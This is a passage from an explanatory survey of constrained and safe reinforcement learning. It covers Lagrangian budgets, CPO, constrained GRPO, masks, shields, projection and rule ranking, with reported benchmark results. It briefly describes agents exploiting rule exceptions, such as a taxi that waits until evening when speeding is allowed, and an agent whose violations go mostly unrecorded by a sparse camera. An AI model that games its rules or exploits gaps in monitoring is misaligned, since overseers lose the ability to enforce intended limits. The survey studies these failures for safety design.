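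They prove that the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with a margin. In a larger version of the monitoring problem, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions respectively. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

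The guarantee covers one long sequence of actions, so it suits a patrol robot that works for months. It is less useful for a product that thousands of people each use once, unless all the copies share one multiplier. The guarantee also requires the program to keep measuring the cost after training.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced an alternative that tries to keep every policy within the budget, including those in the middle of training. The method, CPO, only considers new policies close to the current one, in what optimisation researchers call a trust region. Each update solves

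$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\qquad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more return an action brings than the current policy would on average in that state, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same for cost. The averages use states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take, so the algorithm can estimate them from data it already has. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies. CPO computes a new multiplier for each update, so past violations don't accumulate in it. If no nearby policy meets the budget, the update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

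On the example grid, an idealised version would start with a 1% chance of crossing, raise it step by step and stop at 10%.

Achiam and colleagues also bound how far an update can overshoot. The new policy's cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This can be a weak promise. With $\delta$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the added term is about 1,400$\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound excludes nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm adds further approximations, and Achiam and colleagues therefore build in a safety margin by also charging the agent for a high predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

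"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared its method, CPO, with primal-dual training on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while primal-dual training often overcorrected or undercorrected. A four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method kept roughly to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

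Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in Safety Gym. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) ranks Lagrangian methods first on safety and CPO-based methods second, because the CPO-based methods broke limits on complex robots, though they kept more reward. But Lagrangian training had trouble earning reward with robot arms. CPO also needs a lot of computation, since each update uses second-order information about the policy. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) attributes part of CPO's weaker performance to approximation errors.

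The usual baseline today is a standard algorithm such as PPO with a multiplier added. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a new method on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they compared it with Lagrangian training, damped Lagrangian training, Sauté RL (which shows the agent how much of its budget is left), and a method that ends an episode when the agent exceeds the limit. They did not include CPO, but Hazra and colleagues still use it in their comparisons, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's update.

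### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues added multipliers to GRPO and found that the obvious way to do this breaks the link between the multiplier and the agent's behaviour.

The obvious way is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and pass the total $S$ to GRPO. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can then cancel a change in the multiplier, just as it cancels a change in a fixed penalty. If all eight attempts in a group reach the goal and one touches lava, that attempt has an advantage of −2.65 whether the multiplier is 0.01 or 0.5. In general, cost $k$ acts on the policy with an effective weight of

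$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

relative to its standardised value. $\sigma_{C_k}$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the cost and of the total within the group. Since $\sigma_S$ depends on all the multipliers, changing one of them also changes the effective weight of the reward and of every other cost.

The fix is to standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. With this change, the lava attempt in the example has an advantage of −0.026 with a multiplier of 0.01 and −1.32 with a multiplier of 0.5. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly, because the multiplier applies to standardised violations instead of actual ones. That would matter more with a fixed penalty, but here the multiplier update still compares the actual violation rate with the limit and so corrects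 any error in the scale.

They first tested both versions on their 10×10 lava grid. The agent starts at a random cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. Its battery loses 5% of its capacity per step, and standing still recharges it by 20% per step. Entering lava and letting the battery fall below 10% were each limited to 1%. Each of the five training runs lasted 512,000 episodes.

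With the summed reward, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards their limits and the five runs were more alike. In a variant with a 10% battery limit, the agent trained on the summed reward often failed to reach the goal. The summed version is therefore too cautious on this grid, though a designer who cared only about the lava might not mind.

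On the driving benchmark, the summed version had the opposite fault. The multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below the 99% target while the car's progress kept increasing. With separate standardisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. When collisions later became more frequent, the collision multiplier rose. The table gives results on real scenes and on synthetic ones in which the car starts from a displaced position and has to correct its course.

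| Training | Overall score, real | In drivable area, real | Overall score, synthetic | In drivable area, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 78.9% | 0.444 | 75.6% |
| GRPO on the overall score | 0.612 | 80.0% | 0.381 | 75.9% |
| Constrained GRPO, summed | 0.743 | 88.7% | 0.436 | 78.4% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.774 | 92.8% | 0.516 | 83.0% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 89.1% | 0.536 | 81.2% |

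Using the overall score as the reward worked badly, probably because any serious violation sets that score to zero, so a near miss and a disaster get the same reward. The older combination of PPO with multipliers was competitive with the new method. It had the best score on synthetic scenes and avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of real scenes, against 95.7% for the new method, though it made less progress.

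The last test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required each answer to be correct, in the right format and a whole number. GDPO, the comparison method, sets no limits but also standardises each signal separately. The table gives the share of correct answers on test problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Required in training | PPO with multipliers | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, summed | Constrained GRPO, separate |
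|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

With the largest model, GDPO's answers were half as long as the separate version's, but 12 percentage points fewer were right. A limit on errors prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy for shorter answers in this way. Every model met its limits on the training problems, but none reached the required accuracy on new ones. Girgis and colleagues call the shift small, but it is about ten points for the middle model.

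### What a met budget leaves open

In Lagrangian training, a multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so training normally requires some violations. A designer can start with a high multiplier instead. Achiam and colleagues tried 1,000 on their simplest robot, which then kept to the limit but could earn much less reward. On the example grid, with a step size of 0.5, an agent that started at 1,000 would take the detour for about 20,000 rounds before using any of its budget. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety is crucial during training.

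Even after training, the budget limits only the average cost per episode. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a plain Lagrangian agent to steer a simulated car with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Its average cost was 19.2, within the budget, but 29% of its episodes exceeded 25, and those averaged 48. When they penalised the agent only for the part of each episode's cost above the budget, and showed it the cost so far, the share of episodes over budget fell to 9%. The average return also fell, from 36.7 to 33.3.

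If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier grows without bound. Suppose gusts push the agent on the example grid into the marked cell on 25% of runs if it takes the detour and on 20% if it waits at the outer wall for 100 steps. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.075 in each round that the agent takes the detour. After about 38,000 rounds it passes 2,880, and the penalty avoided by lowering the risk five percentage points exceeds the 144 points of return lost by waiting. The agent then waits instead of doing its task, but it still breaks the rule twice as often as the budget allows, so the multiplier keeps rising.

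Capping the multiplier stops its growth but doesn't solve the problem. Girgis and colleagues make the reward and cost weights add up to 1, and they warn that a single constraint that can't be met can then dominate training and stall progress on the others.

A budget of zero causes problems even when the agent can meet it. If costs are never negative, no policy can be strictly below the limit, so the usual convergence theorems don't apply. The standard multiplier also can't fall, because there is never any slack, so every accidental violation raises it permanently. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual Safety Gym limit from 25 to 0 and found that Lagrangian training became too unstable to earn a reasonable reward. Lagrangian training was meant to replace fixed penalties, but it has trouble with outright prohibitions, which a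 large enough fixed penalty can enforce in theory.

Finally, the multiplier responds only to the cost that the program records. If a camera catches one entry in ten, an agent that crosses the marked cell on every run has an average recorded cost of 0.1 per run. That equals the budget of 0.1, so on average it does not push the multiplier above zero, and there is no penalty to train the agent to stop crossing.

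## Rules the agent cannot break, and rules that outrank the reward

Penalties and budgets discourage a forbidden move but leave it available. A designer can instead remove the move, correct it before the agent carries it out, or have the agent compare violations first and rewards second. All three methods can produce the six-move detour on the example grid, but they behave differently during training, in environments where moves sometimes go wrong, and when the rule itself is a mistake.

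### Removing the move

*Masking* removes forbidden actions from the agent's list before it chooses. On the grid, these are the four moves into the marked cell. The agent also picks its exploratory moves from the shortened list, so if moves always have their intended effect, it stays out of the marked cell from its first training run.

However, a masked agent learns nothing about the rule. If someone lifts the mask, its habit of going round is as fragile as that of an agent that trained with a wall in the centre. How soon it first enters the cell depends on its initial value estimates. If they started at 0, the estimate for the untried move is still 0, so the agent enters only by a random move. If they started at 100, it enters on its first run without the mask.

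A handwritten mask requires someone to know which moves lead to a violation. A *shield* computes these moves from a model of the environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which compute a mask at every step, from post-shields, which replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

When moves can go wrong, the shield also has to decide how much risk to allow. Let $v_h(s,a)$ be the highest probability of staying out of forbidden states for the next $h$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible. The shield of Tappler and colleagues blocks $a$ if

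$$v_h(s,a)<\lambda\,\max_{a'}v_h(s,a').$$

They looked two steps ahead and set $\lambda$ to 0.95. Suppose the cell directly above the mark is slippery, and every move from it has a 10% chance of sliding the agent into the marked cell. From the second column of the top row, the agent can move right onto the slippery cell, which gives $v_2$ = 0.9, or push against the outer edge, which gives 1. The shield blocks the move to the right, so the agent has to pass below the mark. A shield that looked only one step ahead would allow that move, because the agent could slide into the marked cell only on the move after it. No action from the slippery cell has a value above 0.9, so the shield would then have no safer action to choose.

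If the chance of sliding were 4%, the move would have a value of 0.96 and the shield would allow it. An agent that used this route on 20 runs would have a 56% chance of entering the marked cell at least once. A shield guarantees no violations only if the environment is deterministic and the model is complete and accurate.

Designers rarely have such a model, so Tappler and colleagues built one from the agent's experience. They tested the method on slippery grids with pits, where falling in ended the episode and lost the agent 100 points. During training, the shield treated untried actions as harmless, because the agent could not explore otherwise. For the finished agent, Tappler and colleagues recommend treating untried actions as violations.

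A learned shield therefore protects the agent only after some violations have happened. Early in training, agents with and without a shield consistently fell into the pits. On one medium-sized grid, the average return rose above zero after about 10,000 episodes with a shield and 15,000 without. On the two largest grids of that type, unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. On another type, where the pits were farther from the best routes, the shield made hardly any difference.

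### Correcting the move

A robot's actions are often numbers, such as a speed or a steering angle. *Projection* replaces the agent's choice with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the agent on the grid can move any distance up to the width of one cell, and it is in the middle of the cell to the left of the marked one. A full step to the right would end inside the marked cell, so projection shortens it to half a cell, which takes the agent to the boundary. If the agent chooses to move right again, projection shortens the step to zero.

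An agent that always heads straight for the goal would be stuck at that boundary until the episode ended. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of deadlock among the open problems for filters that enforce hard limits, along with situations where no action is permitted.

Projection can also make learning harder. From the middle of the cell, any rightward step of between half a cell and a full cell has the same result, so the agent can't learn from the reward which step length to prefer.

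### Ending the episode

Many test environments end the episode when the agent breaks a rule. The agent can still break the rule, but losing the reward from the rest of the episode deters it.

On the example grid, if entering the marked cell ends the episode, an agent that enters it on its second move finishes with a return of −2. It could otherwise have collected another 48 from that cell, so ending the episode has the same effect as a penalty of 48. This is far above the threshold of 2, so the agent takes the detour. In general, the implied penalty equals the best return still available from the forbidden state.

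The size of this penalty depends on the rest of the task. If the reward for reaching the goal were only 3, the detour would return −3 and stopping in the marked cell would still return −2. The agent would then break the rule to avoid the negative reward for further moves, and it would do so whenever the goal reward was less than 4. With the original goal reward, the agent would break the rule if entering the cell gave a reward of more than 46, even though this would end the episode. An agent on the last step of an episode loses nothing by breaking a rule.

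Ending the episode also makes the goal harder to discover. An untrained agent that moves at random from the start reaches the goal before the marked cell in only about 13% of runs. In the other 87%, the episode ends before the agent finds the goal.

### The same tasks with soft and hard rules

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) provides soft and hard versions of six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom. In the lava task, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items and starts with 1,000 health points. Under the soft rule, each time step on lava removes one point and adds 1 to the cost, so the agent can cross lava to fetch an item. Under the hard rule, any contact with lava removes all remaining health and ends the episode. In the weapon-carrying task, an overloaded agent slows down under the soft rule and drops everything under the hard one.

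The agent can still step on the lava, so if a hard rule is one that no permitted policy breaks, these rules are not hard. Tomilin and colleagues made the consequences more severe.

The table gives the average reward and cost of plain PPO and Lagrangian PPO over five training runs on the easiest level. The hard versions also count costs differently, so costs can be compared only within the same version of a task.

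| Task | PPO, soft | PPO, hard | Lagrangian, soft | Lagrangian, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect items among lava | 51.6 / 172.9 | 15.5 / 1,410 | 42.4 / 52.0 | 1.2 / 12.5 |
| Carry weapons to a base | 9.7 / 109.3 | 14.0 / 0.7 | 7.5 / 52.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Collect medicine, avoid poison | 50.8 / 52.4 | 18.1 / 8.3 | 36.4 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Hit enemies, spare bystanders | 78.6 / 41.1 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
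| Explode barrels safely | 29.7 / 14.3 | 3.7 / 12.5 | 21.5 / 5.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| Climb down a cave | 243.4 / 475.6 | 38.4 / 10.0 | 147.2 / 45.0 | 194.4 / 0.7 |

In the weapon-carrying task, PPO never took the cost into account, but under the hard rule it still learned to leave heavy weapons alone, because breaking the rule made it drop everything and lose the reward for delivery. Losing reward did not deter it enough in the lava task, where its high cost suggests that most episodes still ended in the lava. The agent may have gained more by hurrying than by taking care, or it may never have found a careful route.

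The Lagrangian agents had the opposite problem. In five of the six tasks they earned almost nothing under the hard rule, because they stopped taking the risks they needed to take to learn the task. Tomilin and colleagues identify this as the *safe exploration problem*. In the sixth task, the cave, the Lagrangian agent learned to walk to the bottom without falling. Caution probably didn't prevent learning there because the easiest cave has a staircase with steps well below the height that causes damage, and every bit of descent earns reward.

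A third agent subtracted the cost from its reward at a fixed rate. In the soft version of the cave, it earned 237.7 with a cost of only 0.7, close to PPO's reward. In the hard version, it earned 37.0 because it leapt at the start and the fall ended the episode. The soft version let it survive its early falls and learn from them. Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous budget and gradually reducing it to zero, but did not test this.

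### Ranking violations above reward

A designer who can't remove the forbidden action can still prevent reward from outweighing the rule. Alcaraz gives the agent two value functions. $Q_R(s,a)$ is the usual estimate of future reward, and $Q_V(s,a)$ estimates future violations, each counted as −1. The agent first keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_V$, then picks from those the one with the highest $Q_R$. This is called a *lexicographic* choice because dictionaries order words in a similar way, by first letter and then by second.

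In the cell left of the marked one, a fully trained agent would have these values:

| Move | $Q_V$ | $Q_R$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the mark | −1 | 47 | Dropped in the first round |
| Up | 0 | 45 | Tied for best |
| Down | 0 | 45 | Tied for best |
| Left, back to the start | 0 | 43 | Dropped in the second round |

If the marked cell contained a prize of a million, $Q_R$ for moving right would rise to 1,000,047, but the agent would already have dropped that move before comparing rewards. No fixed penalty can guarantee that the agent rejects the move when rewards have no upper limit. Alcaraz also advises against discounting $Q_V$ when episodes have a fixed end, so that a distant violation counts as much as an immediate one.

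The agent still acts when every option breaks a rule. Suppose marks cover the whole third column, and a second rule forbids staying to the left of it after the tenth step. In a 100-step episode, crossing breaks the first rule once, while waiting breaks the second rule 90 times. The agent therefore crosses, and it takes the shortest crossing because all of them break one rule once. Alcaraz argues that a shield handles such cases badly because an agent behind it learns only about reward. When no legal action remains, the agent can't tell which illegal one leads to the fewest violations later.

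A drawback of strict ranking is that any difference in risk, however small, outweighs the reward. If the detour has a 0.1% chance of slipping into the marked cell and waiting at the wall has none, the agent waits for the whole episode, however large the reward for reaching the goal. Small errors in the estimates can have the same effect. If the agent estimates $Q_V$ as −0.001 for going up and down and 0 for going back to the start, it goes back.

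Alcaraz therefore also tested a version that keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best. The agent applies the tolerance at each decision, so it doesn't limit the total number of violations. If a route offers two shortcuts with one violation each, a tolerance of 1 lets the agent take both.

Both versions ran in a simulated taxi world on a ten-by-ten grid, with rules against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the strict agent broke no rules and earned 77 of the 79 points that were available without a violation. On a map with a short cut across the pavement, the agent with a tolerance of 1 took the short cut and the strict agent did not. The agents learn about violations by committing them, so the ranking does not prevent violations early in training.

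The ranking also didn't stop the agent from exploiting exceptions. In one version of the world, waiting had no cost before the taxi picked up its passenger, and late taxis were allowed to exceed the speed limit in the evening. The agent waited for evening before making the trip.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also separate the task from the rule, but they write the rule as a logical formula that includes a probability. A formula might require the agent to reach the goal while avoiding a pit with probability at least 0.5. Their algorithm searches for the highest reward among the policies that satisfy the formula, so reward still matters when a small risk is unavoidable. They prove only that it finds a local optimum, so another permitted policy may earn more.

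### Three treatments of a comfort rule

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty and projection on the same task, in which a single controller had to heat and cool buildings it had never seen. The rule was to keep every zone within a comfortable temperature range, and the score combined discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

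All three controllers used PPO with the same network and the same information. The first trained on the score itself, which penalizes discomfort at a fixed weight. The second adjusted that weight with a Lagrangian update. For the third, the program replaced each choice with the nearest setting that would keep the zone comfortable according to a thermal model. The table gives the total loss (lower is better) and the part due to discomfort, in thousandths per step, on four building and climate combinations that the controllers had not trained on.

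| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

With projection, the controller followed the rule almost perfectly from the start. The Lagrangian controller needed much longer but ended with the lowest total loss, while the projected controller began to waste energy after about 1.3 million steps. Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. They suggest that training may credit the action the controller chose, although the building receives the corrected one. The results beyond 400,000 steps come from only two runs per method.

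The fixed penalty failed even though it was about four times as large as theory requires. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too diffuse, because all zones of a building share one reward and a violation in one zone barely changes it.

Chen and colleagues also tested a planner that needs no training, because it predicts the result of each setting and picks the best. With a large penalty, the planner matched a version with a hard limit to within 0.2% on the 30 training scenarios. On 48 new buildings, the same penalty scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit, which needed no adjustment, because comfort cost more to maintain in some of them. The hard limit did worse only when they changed the score to value comfort at less than it cost to provide. With the weight on comfort cut to a hundredth, a planner with a small penalty did 28% better.

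No setting can warm a cold building to a comfortable temperature within five minutes, so both the planner and the projected controller needed a fallback. The planner minimised discomfort first and cost second, which is a lexicographic choice. The projected controller used its original action, so it had no protection when the rule was hardest to keep. Even when a comfortable setting existed, the limit applied to the temperature the model predicted, which could differ from the real one.

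### When the rule is wrong

Suppose the hazard in the centre of the grid disappears but nobody removes the mask. The agent never tries the straight route, so it can't learn that the route is safe, and it loses 2 points per run until a person removes the mask. An agent that had learned from penalties to avoid the cell would discover the change through its occasional random moves.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study this trade-off in a model of selection. Many copies of an agent repeatedly face a choice between completing a task and respecting a rule of conduct. Each time, people reward one of the two actions. The copies that took it reproduce and the others disappear. If people have rewarded the task action $k$ times in $n$ encounters, each copy takes it with probability

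$$f=\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as counts of imaginary earlier encounters, in which people rewarded the task action $\alpha$ times and restraint $\beta$ times. A large $\beta$ therefore means that the agent starts with a strong belief in the rule. As $\beta$ grows without limit, $f$ goes to zero whatever the agent experiences, and the belief becomes a prohibition.

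The table uses $\alpha$ = 1. The first three rows assume that the rule is right, so people never reward the task action in ordinary use. In the last row, people reward it 5% of the time.

| | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 10,000 | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per copy in 139 encounters | 4.52 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Chance that 100 copies commit none | below 0.01% | 25% | 100% |
| Task-only encounters that undo 100 encounters of rewarded restraint | 100 | 10,099 | never |
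| Chance that a group of 100 copies survives if the rule is sometimes wrong | 92% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a single violation would end the deployment, only the prohibition is certain to prevent it. With the stronger belief, each copy almost never breaks the rule, but 100 copies together still have a 75% chance of at least one violation. When the rule is sometimes wrong, the stronger belief is about as dangerous as the prohibition, because too few copies ever take the task action for the group to survive an encounter that rewards it. Brennan and colleagues conclude that prohibitions suit specific situations where the designer is confident of the rule and violations would do serious harm, and that agents should learn the rest.

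They also trained small neural networks, first with human-style rewards and then on the task alone. One type learned by repeating its own rewarded actions, as many reinforcement learning agents do. How long its learned restraint lasted depended on what it continued to train on. When it trained only on its newest experience, it took the forbidden action every time after ten task-only encounters per situation, but it kept obeying the rule when it also trained on its whole history.

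In the model, every copy that refuses a rewarded task disappears, which exaggerates the harm of a mistaken prohibition. On the example grid, an unnecessary mask loses the agent only 2 points per run. Brennan and colleagues also consider a gentler version in which some of the refusing copies survive. Always refusing can then be the best policy even if people occasionally reward the task action, as long as they do so less often than some threshold. An agent could keep the rule without exception while its estimate of how often people reward the action stayed below that threshold, and abandon the rule once evidence raised the estimate above it.
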